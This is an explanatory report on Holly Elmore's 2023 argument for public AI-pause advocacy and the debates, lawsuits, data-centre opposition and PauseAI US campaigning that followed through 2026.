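# Holly Elmore's 2023 case that public advocacy for an AI pause could succeed, and what followed

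## What did Elmore argue in September 2023?

Holly Elmore is an American evolutionary biologist who became a campaigner against the development of advanced artificial intelligence. On 20 September 2023 she published "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public" on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many early workers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, came from EA, and most of them did technical research or quiet policy work. Elmore argued that they were neglecting the public and should ask ordinary people to support an AI pause. By this she meant a global, indefinite halt to developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) until it is safe to proceed. She later founded PauseAI US to seek that public support.

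### The letter and the debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), but no lab paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, said in June that he had never expected anyone to agree and had only wanted his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the row over the letter had deepened public unease about AI. Elmore's case depends on that longer-term effect on public opinion.

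Her essay was one of the commissioned posts in the EA Forum's AI Pause Debate Week. In *Debate series*, Ben West (2023) announced eleven participants, two of them anonymous, and said he did not expect them to reach a consensus. Most of them wrote about whether a pause would be good. Nora Belrose thought it would backfire, and a researcher at a major AI lab wanted conditional pauses. In a comment on West's announcement, a reader, NickLaing, complained that the posts so far had skipped a separate question, whether a *campaign* for a pause could do good across all its possible outcomes. Elmore replied that her piece would cover why pause advocacy can work. Her post has the highest score on the forum's index page for *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, at 263 points, so forum users were at least not hostile to the idea.

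By her own account, Elmore did not work on AI safety until pause advocacy became an option. She had a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. At the think tank, Rethink Priorities, she researched the welfare of wild animals. Much of her model of how campaigns succeed comes from the animal movement.

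### Why she thought advocacy could work

Elmore began with American cases in which she thought advocacy had clearly mattered, though she conceded that it is hard to prove what causes a social change. The first was the abolition of slavery, with Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel, Frederick Douglass's speeches and John Brown's uprisings all adding to the pressure for it. She also cited the National Woman's Party, which pressed Woodrow Wilson on votes for women, the temperance movement, which brought about national prohibition, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which she linked to the stigma on drink-driving and the drinking age of 21. She argued that even if advocacy works only occasionally, or only affects the outcome when larger forces are closely balanced, it is worth doing because the stakes are so high and the advocates so few.

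The cases support little more than that. Elmore chose only successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns fail. The first three took generations, and some of her readers thought they had five years. Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933, so it is an awkward precedent for a halt that has to hold indefinitely. None of the campaigns tried to stop an industry from developing a new technology. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, Elmore named closer models, the environmental movement and the movement against nuclear proliferation. That October, Charlie Harrison explored precedents involving technology further in EA Forum posts on the protests against genetically modified crops and on whether societies have ever rejected a technology.

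In her second step, Elmore divided tactics into an inside game, which means working within the institutions one wants to change, and an outside game, which means pressuring them from outside. The AI safety field relied almost entirely on the inside game, and she thought this was an accident of timing. Until 2023, AI risk lay beyond the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, so an outside campaign would have failed. ChatGPT brought AI risk into that range, but the field had not yet adjusted its tactics.

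Elmore used animal advocacy as her example of a full range of advocacy. The Humane League wins welfare commitments from food companies, and it also holds protests. Members of more radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a factory farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. A company facing that prospect has more reason to make a voluntary commitment. Several people had told Elmore that they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" than campaign in public, and she thought they had misunderstood how the Humane League gets its results. She also expected a flank effect, in which a group that asks for a complete halt makes people who ask for licences or testing look moderate.

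Elmore also made two harsher criticisms of the inside game. First, she argued that it confuses the public. Most people don't see why anyone would help build a technology they think might kill everyone, so they may conclude that the warnings are insincere or an attempt to capture regulators. Second, she argued that people who depend on AI companies for a salary or access to models tend to adopt the companies' views. Her example was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which needed the companies' permission to test their models for dangerous capabilities. With enough outside pressure, she wrote, the companies might beg ARC to evaluate their work. She admitted that her account of ARC's thinking rested on private conversations.

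### Why "Pause", and what it could achieve short of a pause

Elmore argued that a campaign needs a message that still works when shortened. She thought "Align AI" was a poor slogan because alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, is so subtle that a small misunderstanding could produce a bad law. "Regulate AI" can mean many conflicting things. "Pause AI" is short, and even a garbled version of it would still push policy in a safe direction. She also thought a pause was feasible, since Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, training took enormous computing power, and only a few developers could afford it. In her view, a pause would address every kind of AI harm at once, from lost jobs to extinction.

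Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, pressed her on this in a conversation that jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he gave at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore answered that audiences take away a broader message, that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible response that does not involve building it. Miles also worried that people would hear a demand to stop all AI, including narrow systems that save lives. She replied that she thought she did mean development and deployment. In her essay she had asked only for a halt to developing frontier models, so her reply suggests that the slogan was easier to misread than she claimed. Participants in the debate also had trouble with the term. Zach Stein-Perlman posted a notice under West's announcement explaining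 what "pause" most likely meant when nobody had defined it.

Miles also disagreed with Elmore about using a broad range of arguments. He said that someone who makes three arguments lets opponents answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore was not sure that this holds outside a debate, since people can have different reasons for wanting the same thing.

Elmore thought advocacy could lead to a pause directly, because politicians read polls and letters, some become convinced, and some voters vote on the issue. She also expected the demand for a pause to have side effects that she valued nearly as much, and her essay is most careful in explaining how advocacy could help even if no pause ever came.

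- It would make lesser measures easier to pass. A licensing regime looks mild beside a halt, and politicians who support one need public backing against the industry's lobbyists.
- It would move the burden of proof. Critics then had to show that AI was dangerous, and she wanted companies to have to show that it was safe. She called this her broad goal, with the pause as the best message for reaching it.
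- It would change the starting point of the argument. If people take not building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) as the baseline, they stop seeing each restriction as the loss of something they were about to have.
- Companies might adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image with a suspicious public.

Elmore argued that even the delay from slow regulatory procedures would help. She pointed to the US law that requires environmental assessments before certain construction projects. A federal body takes 3.4 years on average to finish one of these assessments, and a delay that long would matter a lot to people who expected catastrophe within five years. One commenter found the figure alarming, because if licensing is that slow, whoever ignores it will build the first superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly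 all cognitive tasks). Another replied that any sensible licensing scheme would come with enforced limits on computing power.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on West's announcement, found even this too legalistic. He thought the campaign might get most of its power from attaching moral stigma to reckless AI development, whether or not anyone wrote a workable law.

### The polls

Elmore called the public "shockingly supportive" of a pause. These were her figures, all for US adults:

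| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| YouGov, in the week after the March letter | 58–61% for a pause on AI research, depending on the framing |
| Rethink Priorities' replication of that poll | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, released 11 August 2023 | 76% worry about extinction risks from machine intelligence; 82% want to go slowly and deliberately; 82% do not trust tech executives to regulate themselves |
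| Poll of 21–27 August 2023 | 58% for a six-month pause |

The poll numbers are fairly consistent, but they don't measure support for Elmore's proposal. The August question was about a six-month pause, while she wanted a global halt with no end date. Respondents also give up nothing by saying yes.

One commenter used the polls to question Elmore's case, asking why advocates should spend effort persuading a public that already agrees when they could go straight to policymakers or try to soften the industry's opposition. Another commenter gave the best answer, which was that almost half of US adults also tell pollsters they support a ban on factory farming, yet no such ban is close. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others, is what counts, and a better test would be where AI ranks among the issues that decide their votes. A third commenter, who had worked on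 replicating the farming poll, qualified the comparison. Support for the farming ban fell to about 15% in the replication, but support for an AI pause had dropped only to 51% under the same treatment, so it looks like a real opinion, though perhaps a shallow one.

This exchange gives Elmore a better argument than the one she made from the polls. If agreement is wide but shallow, the clear task for advocacy is to make people care enough to act on what they already think. In that case, the 2023 figures also could not show whether this was possible.

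### Objections and replies

Elmore named politicisation as the biggest danger. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", the phrase would immediately become associated with his party, his opponents would warm to faster AI development because a pause now seemed unsavoury, and politicians would talk past each other to their own supporters. She did not think much could be done to prevent this. AI would become political whether or not safety advocates joined in, and the best protection was a broad coalition that was hard to pigeonhole. Two days later, Remmelt Ellen argued in the same debate that many other communities already wanted to stop Big Tech. A commenter called Elmore's treatment of politicisation cursory. The criticism was partly fair, because even if AI was going to become political anyway, protests might make it more so. Politicisation comes in degrees and in many forms, some of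 which still let lawmakers talk sensibly. The commenter thought the situation in 2023 was worth protecting, pointing to bipartisan interest in Congress, a coming UK summit on AI safety, and the president of the European Commission speaking of extinction risk.

A related fear was that loud campaigners would hurt the people working quietly inside companies and government. Labs might stop cooperating, and clumsy newcomers might damage relationships in Washington. Elmore thought the newcomers were about where the established Washington people had been five years earlier and would learn. She added that as AI risk became a general topic, one group's conduct would reflect less on everyone else, and that this fear was uncommon in animal advocacy, which has far more radical stunts. Readers with experience contradicted her on that last point. One had campaigned for a ban on fur farming and kept meeting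 people, many of them sympathetic, who objected to activists throwing paint on fur coats, which the campaigner's organisation had never done.

Several readers worried more about tone than about protest itself. One wrote that outside pressure can be considerate, with Martin Luther King as the model, and that hostility makes everyone less truthful and harder to persuade. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. But she would not rule out hostility that stopped short of violence, which she called a hard line. She argued that people say they hate the animal rights group PETA while shifting towards its positions and forgetting that they ever thought otherwise. She offered no evidence for this, and the commenter, also without data, guessed that PETA does net harm. She also wrote that people should come to see what the AI companies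 were doing as hostile and reckless, and at least one reader came away more worried than before.

The technical objection was hardware overhang. If a pause caps the computing power that developers may use while training methods keep improving, the first large training run after the pause could jump far ahead of anything before it, perhaps straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence. Elmore acknowledged that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggested controlling chip production more tightly, or raising the cap on a fixed schedule, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla had called a "moving bright line". On balance, she expected the extra time for research to outweigh the risk, and she presented this as a judgement.

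Others accepted a pause in principle but wanted it later, when researchers could study models that were close to dangerous. Elmore doubted that anyone could tell when models were that close. She wanted a safety margin in case someone broke the pause, and she argued that no one knew how long winning support would take. The same dispute came up in the comments under West's announcement, where tommcgrath defended tests for dangerous capabilities as a way to gather evidence before models became dangerous. Elmore asked what he would do if a test found a dangerous capability, and whether none of his response would overlap with pausing.

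Elmore's case also relied on American opinion. Ipsos polling showed that the United States was among the countries most pessimistic about AI, and one commenter expected it to end up with some of the loosest rules anyway. Elmore replied that she was American, that the US would lead on policy, and that Ipsos had asked about the benefits of current products, a question she would have answered favourably herself. Her reply justifies starting in the US but doesn't address the larger difficulty. She had said that a pause must be global to be a true solution, and she had no evidence about opinion in China.

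The longest argument was about the burden of proof. A commenter observed that societies have usually let inventors go ahead and regulated only after harm appeared, as with asbestos and leaded petrol, and that US regulators began to require proof of safety for drugs only in 1938. The public is also often wrong about safety. In a survey of twenty countries, people in nearly every country were more likely to call genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. Defenders of Elmore's view pointed to bridges, houses and toys, whose makers must show that they are safe. One defender proposed a division that seems about right, in which critics must first show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and each developer must then show that its own system is not. The example of modified food is still a reason not to rely on public opinion to judge risk,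 though using it as a source of political power is a separate matter.

### Barnett's opposite worry

Unlike most of these critics, who feared that advocacy would fail or misfire, Matthew Barnett feared that it might succeed. Posting in the debate the day before Elmore, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed expiry date. He thought effective altruists could raise that chance by pushing for a generic pause. Temporary bans tend to last longer than planned. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. Since nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, a pause that lasts until someone does could run for decades.

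His main objection was that enforcing a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a worldwide police state. Computing gets cheaper every year and training methods get more efficient, so the cost of building a dangerous system keeps falling, and any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. He also objected that a pause would delay medical advances and prosperity, and he did not find the arguments for catastrophe strong enough to justify that delay.

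Elmore and Barnett both thought that public demand could move governments a long way. They disagreed about whether that was good, mostly because they disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Barnett saw an indefinite pause as a trap, but Elmore wanted a policy that allowed for one in case nobody ever solved alignment. Still, in the dialogue that jacobjacob published, she assumed that any pause would eventually end and spoke of losing "some decades". She did not explain how campaigners who had won an indefinite pause would know when to end it.

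### The claims that events could test

Barnett at least gave a range. Elmore set no date by which advocacy should have worked, no probability that it would, and no rule for deciding whether it had. She did make predictions, including some about what would happen if the field carried on as before, and later events can bear on these:

- The public would be receptive to a campaign for a pause.
- Advocacy would be cheap and would bring in new people, without drawing staff away from research or policy work. (At the time she was raising money for her own salary and very little else.)
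- It would not wreck the work of people inside companies and government.
- Asking for a pause would widen the room for other regulation, even if no pause followed.
- Without public advocacy, AI companies would control the story, and the influence that effective altruists hoped to gain by cooperating with them would mostly fail to materialise.

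## Did other opponents of Big Tech become allies?

During the debate week, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety field, posted "We are not alone: many communities want to stop Big Tech from scaling unsafe AI". He was answering people who thought outsiders would never restrict AI effectively because they did not share the goal of preventing extinction. Ellen replied that outsiders were already trying. He was in touch with artists, data workers, journalists, product safety experts and climate researchers who were organising against harms from AI, and he wanted AI safety funders to help pay for their lawsuits.

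### Ellen's plan

A company needs data, workers, customers and computing power to scale up a model. Ellen thought existing law already limited all four, if someone paid to enforce it.

| What a developer needs | Law that could restrict it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Copyright, privacy and child protection law |
| Workers, including poorly paid data labellers | Employment and whistleblowing law |
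| Commercial uses | Product safety, false advertising and tort law (civil claims for harm) |
| Computing power | Environmental regulation |

Ellen wanted to start with artists, whose work companies had scraped from the web without asking or paying. Artists and writers had already filed six class actions in the United States, but he thought the case was stronger in the European Union, where nobody had yet sued.

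He preferred lawsuits to new regulation because lobbyists can water down a bill, whereas a company in court can only defend itself. A lawsuit also depends on whether somebody suffered a particular harm, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can support the same one. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another, over any violations it could find, while Congress argued about the climate. Another EA Forum post, *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, takes the idea much further, to a ban on any machine that learns more than one job.

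Elmore wanted a looser, big-tent coalition. PauseAI US later described itself as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training for whatever reason, including artists, actors and diplomats worried about global inequality. Unlike Ellen's allies, hers had to call for a pause. When a reader complained that Ellen had not mentioned one, he replied that he was all for an indefinite pause, but that getting governments to agree on it was an almost intractable problem of global coordination.

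### What his readers objected to

One reader asked whether any lawsuit could finish within six to twelve months, and offered to donate if so. They expected appeals to drag on until the companies had built what they were trying to build. Ellen thought a treaty would take even longer, because governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on nuclear non-proliferation, whereas many small lawsuits can run at once.

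Another reader pointed out that a lost case can set a bad precedent. Ellen agreed, and said the artists suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes, such as calling its outputs "mosaics". He wanted to prepare the European case more carefully. The same reader thought environmental law didn't target the danger of AI, because an AI that runs on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Ellen conceded this but added that making the hardware also pollutes.

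The most serious objection was that artists might win without reducing the danger. If companies paid fair royalties, or governments gave a generous income to everyone who lost work, most of the people suing might be content while frontier development carried on. Ellen did not believe companies would ever share that much money. He also said artists wanted companies to ask for consent, and that their practical goal, no large models regurgitating their work, was close to what AI safety people wanted.

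A third reader had no objection to protest but feared that nuisance lawsuits would undermine efforts to influence the companies from within, by convincing sympathetic people there that the field was acting in bad faith. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had mostly helped the companies grow, and that a movement afraid of losing access has no leverage. The reader accepted that the old approach had relied too much on inside influence but still wanted to combine it with outside pressure.

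The best defence of Ellen's plan came from a commenter who imagined a new coal plant. The locals are furious because it will spoil their view, and the developer has skipped part of the planning process. Climate campaigners care about neither, and moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the locals without reducing emissions. The commenter argued that the campaigners would still be foolish not to help, because lawsuits cost the developer money and delay it, other sites are hard to find, and the project may never recover. How well this applies to AI depends on how easily a company can find another site or pay the locals to stop complaining.

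### The copyright cases

Three years later, the lawsuits had cost AI companies money, but none of the leading cases had stopped a frontier developer from training models. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), American courts had still not settled by 5 November 2026 whether fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covers training on copyrighted work.

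The largest payment came from Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was for $1.5 billion and was approved in July 2026. The payment was for how Anthropic had acquired the books, since it had won on training. Meta also won a similar case in June 2025. Both judges ruled only on the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), so other courts could still decide differently.

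On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using the company's summaries of court opinions to train a legal search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as the first such ruling by a US appeals court, and notes that Ross's product was not generative AI. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the decision still threatens the makers of chatbots. Authors themselves disagree about the decision, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) protests that the court did "a disservice to fair use". On Mills's reading, the court denied fair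 use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If other courts follow, developers will have to buy licences, which is roughly what Ellen's critic predicted.

Ross is also the clearest example of a lawsuit shutting down an AI product. The company closed its platform in 2021, five years before the appeal ended, and blamed the cost of the litigation. But Ross was a start-up fighting a much larger company. OpenAI and Microsoft can pay their lawyers for as long as they need to, and the US government supports their fair use defense. The Justice Department told the judge in the *New York Times* case that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). As of 2 November 2026, the publishers in that litigation, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo,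 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The reader who worried about speed was right, since Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and won its appeal only in 2026. Ellen had cited a prediction market that gave a 24% chance that, in 2027, US copyright law would make it illegal to offer generative AI trained on scraped art. That forecast has not yet been resolved, and the Third Circuit's decision is a reason not to dismiss it.

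### Actors, unions and churches

In a late 2024 funding appeal, PauseAI US wrote that it was working with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, to "add an x-risk dimension" (x-risk, or existential risk, is the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad). The union's concerns were mostly about digital copies of performers. PauseAI US also hoped to serve as a plaintiff in suits that friendly lawyers were developing against AI companies, which is close to what Ellen had in mind.

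In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it. PauseAI US did not claim credit for the union's support in its appeal.

The union also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories are the nearest thing so far to the broad coalition Elmore wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, gathered the coalition in New Orleans in January 2026 and published its 33 principles on 4 March. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve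 Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. Elmore signed too, as did Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US.

One principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes close to Elmore's demand. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Like Elmore's pause, this prohibition has no end date and puts the burden of proof on developers. But companies could still train frontier models short of superintelligence, and the principle sits among others on child safety, labelling, monopolies and legal liability. Signing also committed nobody to much, because signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's text, "agree with the spirit" of the principles.

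SAG-AFTRA's next actions are a better guide to its priorities. Within weeks it announced that it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's framework for AI policy, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The framework includes preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI rules, including laws like SB 1047. The union liked the framework's protections against digital replicas and its support for licensing, and agreed that courts should settle disputes over training data without new legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reports that the union's executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had meanwhile called collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. These are sensible priorities for a union, but actors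 who get good contracts and licence fees don't also need a pause.

### Data centres

People with other grievances have obstructed the industry most over computing power, even though environmental law looked like the weakest part of Ellen's plan. They have relied mainly on planning fights and local politics, and less on lawsuits. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks the opposition. The first row below comes from its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Fortune (2026) gives the group counts for the end of 2025 and for March 2026, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the projects for that quarter. The last row comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

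| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | 142 in 24 states | $64 billion |
| End of 2025 | 396 | n/a |
| January to March 2026 | 833 in 49 states | at least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 in 49 states | 45, worth $68 billion |

These totals mix cancellations with delays. In the first report, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed the other $46 billion. The number of groups barely grew in the second quarter of 2026, though the affected projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

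Polls also show opposition to local AI data centres. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed one in their area (48% strongly and 23% somewhat), according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). By mid-August, 75% of registered voters in a Heatmap Pro survey were opposed, and strong support had dropped from 13% to 4% in a year, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

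Opponents of data centres give reasons that have little to do with what AI models might do. Half of the opponents in the Gallup poll mentioned water, energy or the environment, 22% mentioned quality of life and a fifth mentioned higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. Only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, as Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports, so the opposition isn't simply local. It doesn't seem to be a proxy for fear of AI either. In the survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, regular users of AI were less negative than other people about the technology, but not about data centres.

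It is unknown whether any of this has slowed the training of a frontier model. The largest US technology companies still planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on data centres, and a company that loses one site can try another. Developers are also trying to address the complaints by building their own power plants and using cooling systems that need less water. These measures may placate the neighbours, although new gas plants annoy them further, but they do nothing about the risk that Elmore and Ellen had in mind.

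### Do allies need the same motive?

Some campaigners think it doesn't matter much whether allies share their reasons for opposing AI. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that data-centre protesters are not protesting against AI in the abstract, but argues, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A march in London in February 2026 took the same approach. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, the international group separate from Elmore's, told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

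Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, disliked a London protest he attended that month. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that he found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", which he did not want to support. Others in AI safety worry about alliances that hold together only because each member means something different by the same words. When such an alliance gains power, its members may use it for their own priorities, and catastrophic risk could be the first issue they drop.

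SAG-AFTRA's support for the White House framework fits that worry, though it is only one union. It had also backed SB 1047, so it may well help again when a bill serves both sides. Such help is enough for Ellen's purposes, because opponents can delay a data centre whatever they believe. Elmore needed support that would last, because a pause has to hold even after artists have their licences and neighbours have cheaper electricity. The unions and churches behind the declaration have endorsed something close to a pause on superintelligence, but most of the groups with proven power to obstruct AI companies are asking for something else.

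## What has PauseAI US done, and what can be credited to it?

Most of the potential allies wanted something other than a pause, so Elmore built an organisation that would ask for one directly. It began with a protest she led outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023, nine days after her essay appeared. She objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model and strip out its safeguards. She had no staff yet. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she describes crying in a bathroom after one early event because someone had accused her of misleading the press over a mistake she had made.

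The best founding date for PauseAI US is 2024, though no single date marks its founding and the campaign is a year older. Elmore says that a project she ran as an individual on Manifund "evolved into the org". In an appeal from late 2024, PauseAI US attributed its high running costs to "so many startup costs this year". The organisation later became a charity in its own right.

PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI, the international group, partly because American law has its own rules for organisations that lobby. When a donor asked in 2024 which of the two to support, Elmore recommended her own group, PauseAI US, which she thought was better run and would grow in a way that PauseAI could not handle. The similar names make it easy to credit PauseAI US with other groups' work. For instance, *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI UK got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter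 and co-organised the largest AI protest in the world, neither of which can be credited to PauseAI US.

### How the work is meant to function

In its 2024 appeal, PauseAI US said its protests address a "bizarre missing mood": if AI is so dangerous, people reasonably wonder why nobody is in the streets. A protest outside OpenAI or Anthropic gives reporters a story and shows readers that some people are worried enough to turn up, which is meant to widen the range of things politicians feel able to say. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that the protests have been small. Elmore maintains that they drew a lot of news coverage for their size. She has also complained that effective altruists stayed away and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea.

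Volunteers run the local groups. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* (2025), Felix De Simone, the organising director, asked leaders for five to ten hours a week. The leaders hold events, collect signatures and set up meetings with their representatives. This is grassroots lobbying, which means getting constituents to call, write to or meet their lawmakers.

De Simone also lobbies Congress himself. He worked on state campaigns for clean energy and pollinator protection before moving to Washington in August 2024, and within about three months he had spoken to 16 congressional offices. Many had never heard that people might lose control of an AI system. De Simone tries to persuade them to see superintelligence as a doomsday device that threatens everyone, whoever builds it, rather than a weapon that America must build before China does. He then argues for an international treaty,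 citing nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent and explaining how inspectors might track chips and detect large training runs.

By May 2026, PauseAI US reported that it had founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. It was still giving the same totals in October. These totals measure effort, and each is uncertain. Many "meetings with lawmakers" are with their staff. In April the organisation had about 30 local groups and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year, so the total founded may include some that no longer meet. The number of calls may be too low, since callers had to report them on a Google form. PauseAI US was trying to raise $10,000 for software that would count them automatically.

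Some of the growth may also be due more to a book than to organising. PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Elmore said in a mid-2026 podcast interview, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she still heard every day about people who came to the movement because they had read the book.

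By then she had moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told Shapira she had expected to spend much of her time protesting against the industry, but that the organisation now focused on contact between constituents and elected officials. Other groups were holding protests, and she thought her own protests had helped to start something in San Francisco. That is possible, though the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 pause letter had made AI risk a public issue before her first protest.

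### PauseCon 2026

In April 2026, PauseAI US brought its volunteers to Washington for PauseCon, a conference that combined training, lobbying and a protest. PauseAI had already used the name for events in Europe. The organisers who came included people from New York, California, Boise and Anchorage. One had gone to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line, and others immediately planned to copy the idea. Another had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it gave its support.

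De Simone scheduled congressional meetings for at least sixty people. The volunteers' two main requests were for members of Congress to support a global treaty to halt frontier AI and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. They could also offer a compromise, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. This sequence applies Elmore's 2023 theory, since the bill should look modest after a request for a worldwide halt. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who spoke at the event, suggested saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify a treaty.

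It is hard to tell how the meetings went, because being polite to visitors is part of a congressional staffer's job. Some staff asked serious questions, including how soon the danger might arrive and what contact the group had with AI companies (it has none, by policy). Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso, was due to meet the volunteers herself but was held up by a vote and could only say hello. Some participants had only Democrats to lobby, while Republicans ran the committees that could have called a hearing.

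On Monday 13 April the volunteers demonstrated in front of the Capitol. A few passers-by stopped to talk, but Washington sees a lot of protests and this one attracted little notice. It probably mattered more to the people taking part, many of whom had never lobbied before. That benefits a group that depends on volunteers, but it is not the same as influencing Congress.

### The money

Elmore claimed in 2023 that advocacy would be cheap, but a year later PauseAI US nearly ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, gave PauseAI US nothing in its main round, and the organisation had only enough money to last until the end of 2024. It needed just under $300,000 a year, of which $260,000 was for three people's salaries and the rest was for events and running costs. An emergency appeal raised $100,000, most of it from one supporter who gave a bitcoin.

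Around the start of 2026, Elmore said the organisation had an annual budget of $440,000 and still had three staff. She hoped to raise $1 million. In *PauseAI US* (2026), published on 12 May, the Future of Life Institute listed a $200,000 grant to her organisation, almost half of that annual budget. The institute funds PauseAI separately.

These are small sums for a national campaign. In September 2025, PauseAI told its supporters that AI lobbyists planned to spend more than $100 million fighting regulation, enough to fund PauseAI US for over 200 years. A small budget doesn't show that the campaign is good value, though, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what another meeting or a hundred more calls would achieve.

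Vael Gates, who once founded a grassroots group, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots organisations are still badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thinks this lack of money makes them cautious when they could be ambitious.

### The 99–1 vote

PauseAI US claims one victory in Congress. On its fundraising page, it says that about 500 of the calls it inspired went towards "successfully preventing" federal preemption of state AI laws.

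In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. PauseAI US (2025) asked its followers to tell their senators they opposed the clause. It also wanted senators to object to it under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of this kind of bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

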